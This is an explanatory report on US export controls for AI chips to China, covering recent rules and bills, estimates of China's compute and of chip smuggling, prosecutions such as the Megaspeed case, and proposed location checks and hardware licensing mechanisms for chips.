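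The AI Diffusion Rule's main duties would have started on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* recounts that critics had argued the limits were too broad and would push customers towards foreign suppliers. The bureau instead issued guidance advising exporters to be wary of, for example, a customer that had never bought AI chips before October 2022 or would not give a final delivery address. The bureau also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US law, because it believed that Huawei had produced them with American technology without permission.

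This kind of guidance depends on the exporter's judgement of each customer. A quota limits how many chips can be diverted even when the exporter judges badly, but it also restricts honest customers.

The change also left the law unclear, because the unenforced rule had absorbed some of the earlier requirements and lawyers disagreed about which ones survived. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that the bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries needed licences, and that such subsidiaries might have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. Trump administration officials dispute whether that gap existed.

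The administration drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, but withdrew it on 13 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official called the draft preliminary.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a much narrower rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting other officials. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, restored earlier licence requirements for other countries of concern and introduced controls on remotely renting chips to Chinese companies.

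Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company building an identical one there would have to apply. The exemption makes sense if American owners are less likely to pass chips on because US authorities can punish them more easily. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, whatever the risk of diversion.

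The bureau has threatened governments as well as companies. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it or impose new licence requirements on it.

### The AI Overwatch Act

The executive branch made all of these changes, and it can loosen a control as quickly as it tightened it. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, soon after Trump's decision on the H200, would give Congress a role in approving sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) describes a procedure modelled on the one for arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before letting an adversary buy chips at least as capable as the H20, and lawmakers would have 30 days to review the sale.

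Under the arms-sale procedure, Congress can stop a sale only by passing a resolution, which the president may veto. It has never blocked an arms sale that way. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* nevertheless calls the use of this procedure for chips a veto. Other parts of the original bill would have had a more immediate effect. It would have ended existing licences and imposed a ban until the administration submitted a new strategy. It would also have let trusted American companies operate restricted chips abroad without certain licences, as long as they kept control of the hardware.

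The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, which would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, on 21 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that this version had two tiers of oversight, with the H200 and MI325X in the lower one. By December, a version led by Senator Jim Banks had shortened the minimum ban on Blackwell-class chips to 18 months.

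According to The Business Times, the Act was in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act on 9 December 2026 and was not yet law. The Senate had passed a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, a year earlier, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Support for the new controls increased because of a recent hearing where lawmakers from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China.

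### How much computing power China has

If the licences work, China should have less compute than it would otherwise. Epoch AI estimates each country's share of AI compute from customs records and data on domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, instead added up every source of chips it could identify, in H100-equivalents:

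| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

China's total, including rented chips in other countries, is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Without the rented chips, China has about 1.8 million, or 9%, which is close to Epoch AI's figure from customs records. A Chinese government speech put the country's AI capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

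ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino also estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known work, and arrived at about 2.8 million. He warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. The figure for rented chips is especially uncertain, because no big American cloud company would tell ChinaTalk how much of its capacity serves Chinese firms.

Estimates based on known data centres show a wider gap. *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries' AI industries, cites Epoch AI estimates from March 2025 of 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China. But that dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

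All of these comparisons use the H100-equivalent, which measures arithmetic performance and suits training better than inference. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s in ChinaTalk's total, but they would count as nearly 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. China may therefore be considerably better supplied for running models than its 10% share implies.

The size of the largest clusters also matters for training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. The estimate is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

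The controls probably account for a good part of China's low share. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China had typically brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue, roughly twice China's share of compute since 2022. But American companies would have pulled ahead somewhat anyway, because they have spent so much on data centres. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They might not have bought a quarter of the world's AI chips even if they could have.

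### What Chinese developers say about shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek says the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company used less compute to train it. That admission is more informative than a general complaint because DeepSeek identifies a weakness in its own product and gives a cause.

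eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that experts in China were more cautious than the publicity around its new models suggested. At a conference in Beijing that month Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American developers within three to five years at 20% or less. Lin said that American companies could devote far more compute to research, while Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve customers.

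Huawei is more optimistic. In August 2025 one of its executives said that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions and that Chinese models rivalled American ones, Geopolitechs reported. Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips, so it has an interest in saying so. Developers who want more chips also have a reason to complain, although publicly admitting that domestic products are inadequate can be awkward in China.

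Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. They can still train on Chinese chips, but at a higher cost. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with claims about Huawei's hardware in a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. If Meituan's account is right, a Chinese company can now train a large model without Nvidia chips, though doing so may still be slower and more expensive.

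### What the gap between models can show

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index 2026 for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the two countries' best models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in 2023. These figures probably don't measure the same thing. The 2023 figures match the gaps that the 2025 Index gave for a test of general knowledge and a test of programming. The 2.7 figure seems to come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If it means a 2.7% difference between Arena ratings of about 1,500, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

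Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models in months, which is easier to interpret. It combines the results of many tests into a single index and records how long it takes a Chinese model to match each American advance. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months.

The effect of the controls is how far Chinese developers are behind where they would be with unrestricted access to chips. With two or three times the compute, they might have been level with American developers or ahead of them. Critics see the short delay between American and Chinese developers as a sign that the controls have failed, but that delay doesn't measure this effect.

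Many of the Chinese models in these comparisons were also trained on chips that the rules allowed. The best-known case is DeepSeek V3, which was trained on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 controls. Its success is much better evidence of how badly the bureau set those first limits than of what Chinese developers could do under effective ones.

Developers that trail American companies can also keep up by reading published research and training their models on the answers of American models. Both are cheaper than finding a new method by experiment. A country very short of compute could remain only a few months behind this way for years.

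A test score also doesn't show how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries may have equally good models, but if one can run ten times as many copies, it can do far more research, programming or military analysis. The bureau's stated concern in 2022 was military use, which no public leaderboard measures.

Prices would be a better test of the export controls. If the controls have a real effect, restricted chips should cost more in China than in countries where anyone can buy them, and the difference should grow when enforcement tightens. If Chinese developers could buy or rent as many Nvidia chips as they wanted at the world price, the controls would have failed, however far behind the developers' models were. Records of how Chinese developers divide their compute would also help, but nobody outside those companies has them. Lin's complaint implies that a shortage leaves less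 compute for research, so research should have received less after the H20 cut-off in April 2025, particularly at companies that could not rent chips abroad.

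## Tracking chips after sale

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. That premium suggests the licence rules have made chips scarce there, but it also gives people a financial incentive to break the rules. Export controls assume that someone can check where a chip ends up, but as Ansari points out, they provide no way to do this.

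### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

Nobody can directly observe how much compute is diverted to China, so Epoch AI estimated it from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to 530,000 to account for undetected cases, assuming that authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of the diverted compute. The quarter is a guess, based partly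 on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, which is the main reason the estimate's range is so wide.

Selling these chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, estimated at anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, for a total of about 700,000 chips.

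Other researchers have produced similar figures, but partly because they share a method. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's model of the Chinese market. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes more of the chips were Nvidia's powerful Blackwells.

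In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Two countries' records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap does not measure how much was smuggled.

Researchers who rely only on documents find far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These records confirm the routes but give little indication of how many chips are smuggled in total.

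Smuggling appears to have grown as the rules tightened. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described smuggling as limited but likely to increase. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when the United States tightened its chip controls. His industry sources said large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. The *Financial Times* found that after the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months.

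### The server case and Megaspeed

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Many of the known cases are small compared with the totals above. A plea agreement with Hao Global, a Texas company, covers 1,776 chips, and another case concerns 400 older A100s. Two much larger cases make up almost 90% of Epoch AI's list.

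In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people over servers worth about $2.5 billion. One of them, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro, the Californian company that made the servers. Prosecutors allege in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, claiming it would use them itself, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They allege that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

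To satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which looked right but did not work. They allegedly used some of the same dummies, with labels and serial numbers attached, to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection.

Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its checks.

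The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none did.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed that same month, and the Justice Department then took over the investigation. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until November 2026, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers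 Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked whether officials halted the investigation at some point.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked the two cases in a new indictment. They allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China, working with Liaw and Chang. Shao is also a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which said in November that its business was lawful (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of direct involvement (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). Huang told senators that Nvidia found diversion hard to control because it probably happened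 at its "customer's customer's customer".

The new indictment also complicates the estimates. Epoch AI had counted the two cases separately because the buyer in the server case appeared to be a different company from Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also part of the server case, Epoch AI's list would shrink from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. Its estimate based on the Chinese market would not change.

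### Inspectors, registries and audits

The Bureau of Industry and Security has very few people to look for diverted chips. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and one of them covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau carries out somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there. Those checks cover everything the bureau controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools. Megaspeed's 136,000 processors alone would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. An inspector who spent one minute on each server would need about seven weeks to see them all.

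Fortunately, an inspector can check a random sample. If a fraction *m* of the chips is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them at random, the chance of discovering at least one gap is

$$P = 1 - (1 - m)^n$$

If 37% of the chips were missing, the share Bloomberg's figures imply for Megaspeed, ten checks would find at least one missing 99% of the time. If 5% were missing, it would take 60 checks to find one about 95% of the time. A small inspectorate could therefore catch large thefts from declared sites if it knew which chips should be there and could recognise a fake.

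A chip registry would list each chip's identity, owner and address. The seller would make the first entry, and every later owner would have to report a sale or a move, much as car owners do. Without such a list, an inspector who finds 1,000 chips in a data centre can't tell whether there should be 1,500. A dishonest owner can file false entries, so the registry is useful only if someone checks it against the actual chips.

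On-site audits are the obvious way to check where chips are, but advance notice makes them less reliable. Allen's testimony cites an investigation by the technology news site *The Information*, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Short notice makes this harder, but American officials still need another government's permission to inspect sites on its territory.

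That government may also have different laws to enforce. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, states that the country does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police and customs service have nonetheless investigated Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. Lying to a supplier can be an offence in Singapore even if sending the chips to China is not.

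An inspector can detect a fake by checking the chip itself instead of its label. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 contain a secret cryptographic key, which they use to produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the chip. The inspector chooses a server and sends it a random number for the chip to sign. A dummy server can't produce a valid signature, and a genuine chip can't produce another chip's signature unless someone has stolen that chip's key.

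Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had also hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert. These trackers can provide good evidence against a suspect, but they are impractical for monitoring millions of chips.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Location verification uses the same signed reply, but over a network, so nobody has to visit the data centre. It works like this:

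1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and records the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. A valid signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can have recorded the answer beforehand.
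5. The server works out the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in that time.

The last step depends on the speed of light. If *t* is the measured round trip, *s* is the shortest time in which the chip could produce a signature and *v* is the speed of the signal, then

$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{v \times (t - s)}{2}$$

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, and the server ignores the signing time. The signal could have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. If signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, the limit falls to 800 kilometres. Signals can travel faster by radio, so a very cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the first limit from 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres.

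An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make light travel faster, so the chip can seem farther from the server than it is, but never closer. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server through fibre. If a reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shanghai or anywhere else in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be in China or might simply have a bad connection. The verifier can repeat the test, keep the fastest reply and try from other servers.

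Near a border the test has to be much more precise. Guangzhou is about 800 kilometres from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from either city. To rule out all of China, the server would need a reply in around 1.5 milliseconds, and even a small uncertainty about the signing time would matter. A government might prefer to inspect such sites in person.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worked out this approach for AI chips in a 2024 report. They expected it to be cheap, because existing chips could probably do it after an update to their built-in software. The main expense would then be the trusted servers. To use invented numbers, a government running 500 servers at $10,000 a year each would spend $5 million a year. With two million exported chips, that is $2.50 a year per chip, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

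Nvidia already has software that does something similar. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Installation is optional, and smugglers have good reason not to install it.

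A compulsory system would still have weaknesses. Someone who owns a chip for years may try to extract its key or alter its software. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, since they can't expect to make tampering impossible. The test also locates only the chip, and the person using it may be renting it from another country.

Chips that don't respond are probably the harder problem. Smugglers can keep a chip off the internet, but legally held chips also stop responding when they break or their owners store them. If 1% of two million chips failed to respond in a given month, officials would have 20,000 cases to look into. They would do better to look for clusters, such as a single customer with a third of its chips not responding, and send inspectors there. A government could also have unresponsive chips disabled, but that requires a limit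 built into the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. That version requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show, as far as is practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The mechanism can be a location check based on network delay, a periodic audit at the buyer's site, or a statement from the company. The Commerce Department would decide which to require.

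Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when they had evidence of tampering. They would have a reasonable time to repair the mechanism before reporting. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which would amount to a registry.

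Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the March deadlines with those in the original bill:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
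| Use of stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if the Commerce Department finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026 on the March terms, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The first requirement would cover chips already abroad only if someone exported or transferred them again, which smugglers would be unlikely to report.

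Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the Act and related chip bills in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times reported that on 9 December 2026 the Act was in a defence bill that had not passed, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Negotiators may have changed its terms since March.

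The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately reacted differently. He recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about his account.

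Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Nvidia has since built, and the physics is not in doubt. The association has a stronger case when it calls the methods untested. Software that locates the chips of willing customers may perform much worse against owners who want to deceive it. A useful trial would put a few thousand chips in ordinary data centres, move some of them secretly, and measure how many of those the system detected and how many honest owners it wrongly flagged.

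The complaint about feasibility also applies to only some of the mechanisms the bill allows. Periodic audits are feasible, since Super Micro and the Commerce Department already conduct them. But the defendants in the server case allegedly prepared for this kind of check with a warehouse of dummy servers. If the Commerce Department chose only announced audits, exporters could comply with the Act without making such deception much harder.

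## Limits built into the chip

A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but whoever has the chip can keep using it. Some engineers therefore want AI chips to count the computations they do, or to stop working unless their permission to run is renewed. These limits would stay with the chip wherever it went, and a government could tighten or loosen them after the sale.

Chip companies already make many of the parts needed for these limits. AI chips run firmware, the built-in software that controls their basic operation. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at start-up and blocks altered versions. Some chips, including the H100, also have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area for running programs that the machine's owner can't read or change. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), iPhones use features of this kind to block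 unauthorised apps, and many online games use them to prevent cheating.

These features mostly protect owners from outsiders, but a limit on use has to work against the owner, who may have years of unsupervised access to the chip and a laboratory to open it in. Ansari recounts that researchers have repeatedly broken the trusted execution environments in ordinary processors.

### Licences based on existing counters

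The H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic, data sent to other chips and power use. Engineers use them to find faults and speed up programs, but a regulator could use the same counts to ration work. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a scheme that would work roughly like this:

1. The owner asks a licence provider, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, for permission to do a certain amount of work.
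2. The provider sends back a small file with the permitted amount, the chip's identity number and a serial number, and signs it with a private key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot alter. It also checks that the identity number is its own and that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted. The owner therefore can't forge a licence, use it on several chips or use it twice.
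4. A meter counts down as the chip works. It could count clock cycles, which are easy to track and rise roughly in line with the number of operations in training.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

In a design from the research organisation RAND, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1% of its normal speed. Intel already sells some processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

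A meter on one chip reveals little about the size of a training run. At 40% of its advertised speed, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. It would need 800 years to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about two weeks, and each chip's meter would show the same count as if the chip had spent that time answering users' questions at the same pace. The licence provider would have to find out which chips worked together and add up their counts.

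The main attraction of this design is that it could be introduced quickly. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year through a firmware update. The chips would need secure boot, memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, and protection against reinstalling old firmware, all of which the H100 appears to have.

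It is also the easiest design to defeat. Ansari considers it the weakest of the proposed ways to meter chips, because firmware can reach the counters, which were not built to resist tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack on secure boot. The attacker installs altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this can accept the altered firmware.

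### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers do with its chips. In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia gave its new RTX 3060 card a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers.

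Nvidia said the limiter relied on a "secure handshake" between the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the program a computer uses to control the card). Within weeks, Nvidia published a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*.

Nvidia then put a revised limiter on most cards in the series. By August 2021, NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, had got the cards back to 70% of full mining speed. In May 2022 it announced that it had fully unlocked all but two models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that it reached 90% on those two later that month.

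The limiter still slowed miners for much of the time between its release and September 2022, when Ethereum's developers ended mining. But a year is short compared with the roughly three or four years that developers use AI chips for frontier work.

The limiter had to distinguish mining from everything else people do with a graphics card. A licence for AI chips would avoid this difficulty because a meter can count all work alike. But as with the limiter, one person could find a workaround for a firmware licence and everyone else could download it. Signatures would not help if the manufacturer accidentally released a signed version without the limit, much as Nvidia did with its driver.

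### Thousands of small locks

A workaround is harder to share if it requires physically altering each chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of "security blocks" across every AI chip. Each block is a small circuit that controls an essential part of the chip, such as a switch that sends data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

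Each block works on its own:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own wiring. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
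5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, that part of the chip stops again.

The chip stops when it doesn't receive new permission, so it doesn't need an "off" signal, which a smuggler could block by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

The random number keeps an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, received two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about 3.7 × 10^13 licences. Each random number is 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers, and the chance that a new one would match any earlier one is about 1 in 10^25.

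Petrie also estimates how much of the chip the blocks would take up. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The rest of the block is very small, so Petrie allows 40,000 in all. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share for 10,000 blocks is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{4 \times 10^8}{8 \times 10^{10}} = 0.5\%$$

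The blocks would also take up about 0.5% of the chip's area if they were as dense as the rest of it. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is too few once designers add defences against power disturbances and against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use. The second defence matters less here, because Petrie's main design keeps no secret on the chip. Even if each block were five times as large, the blocks would take up only 2.5% of the area, so size alone probably won't rule the design out.

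Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret billion-dollar project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Laboratories can rewire a circuit with a focused beam of ions, but the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the newest chips, and an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to each chip. A government that helped to design or manufacture the chips could unlock them more easily by adding a hidden bypass before production. Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips to check for a bypass.

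In the example above, the authoriser would sign 20 billion licences a day, so computers would have to issue them automatically under rules agreed in advance. The authoriser would also need a backup for network failures. Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days and, in an emergency, delivering them by satellite or on a storage device carried to the data centre.

As of April 2026 nobody had made a chip with these blocks, and engineers can't add them to chips that already exist.

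### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

Security blocks can stop a chip, but they don't check what it is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also monitor some of the activity inside the AI chip.

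Suppose two countries agree to limit the compute used to train any one model. The guarantee processors in one country's data centre would count operations, exchange signed totals and produce a statement that a model had stayed below the limit. The other country could check the signatures without learning the exact total or anything about the model's design.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run that lacked certain safety tests. The chip's owner alone or a group of governments could have the right to set those rules. To keep the rules current, the processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived.

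All of this depends on the case around the chip. A tamper-evident case shows inspectors whether someone has opened it, which is enough to check claims about past use. Enforcing a rule about future use requires a case that responds to tampering, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break it open. Sensors would detect the intrusion and erase the key that the chip uses to sign statements. They could also blow thousands of microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip.

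IBM and Private Machines already sell sealed security devices with the highest rating under the US government's standard, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. Petrie and Aarne don't know how well these devices would withstand attacks by a government laboratory. AI chips also produce a lot of heat, which has to escape through a case designed to keep probes out.

Even with a perfect case, the guarantee processor could not determine, for example, whether someone using a model to search for security flaws in a computer system intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

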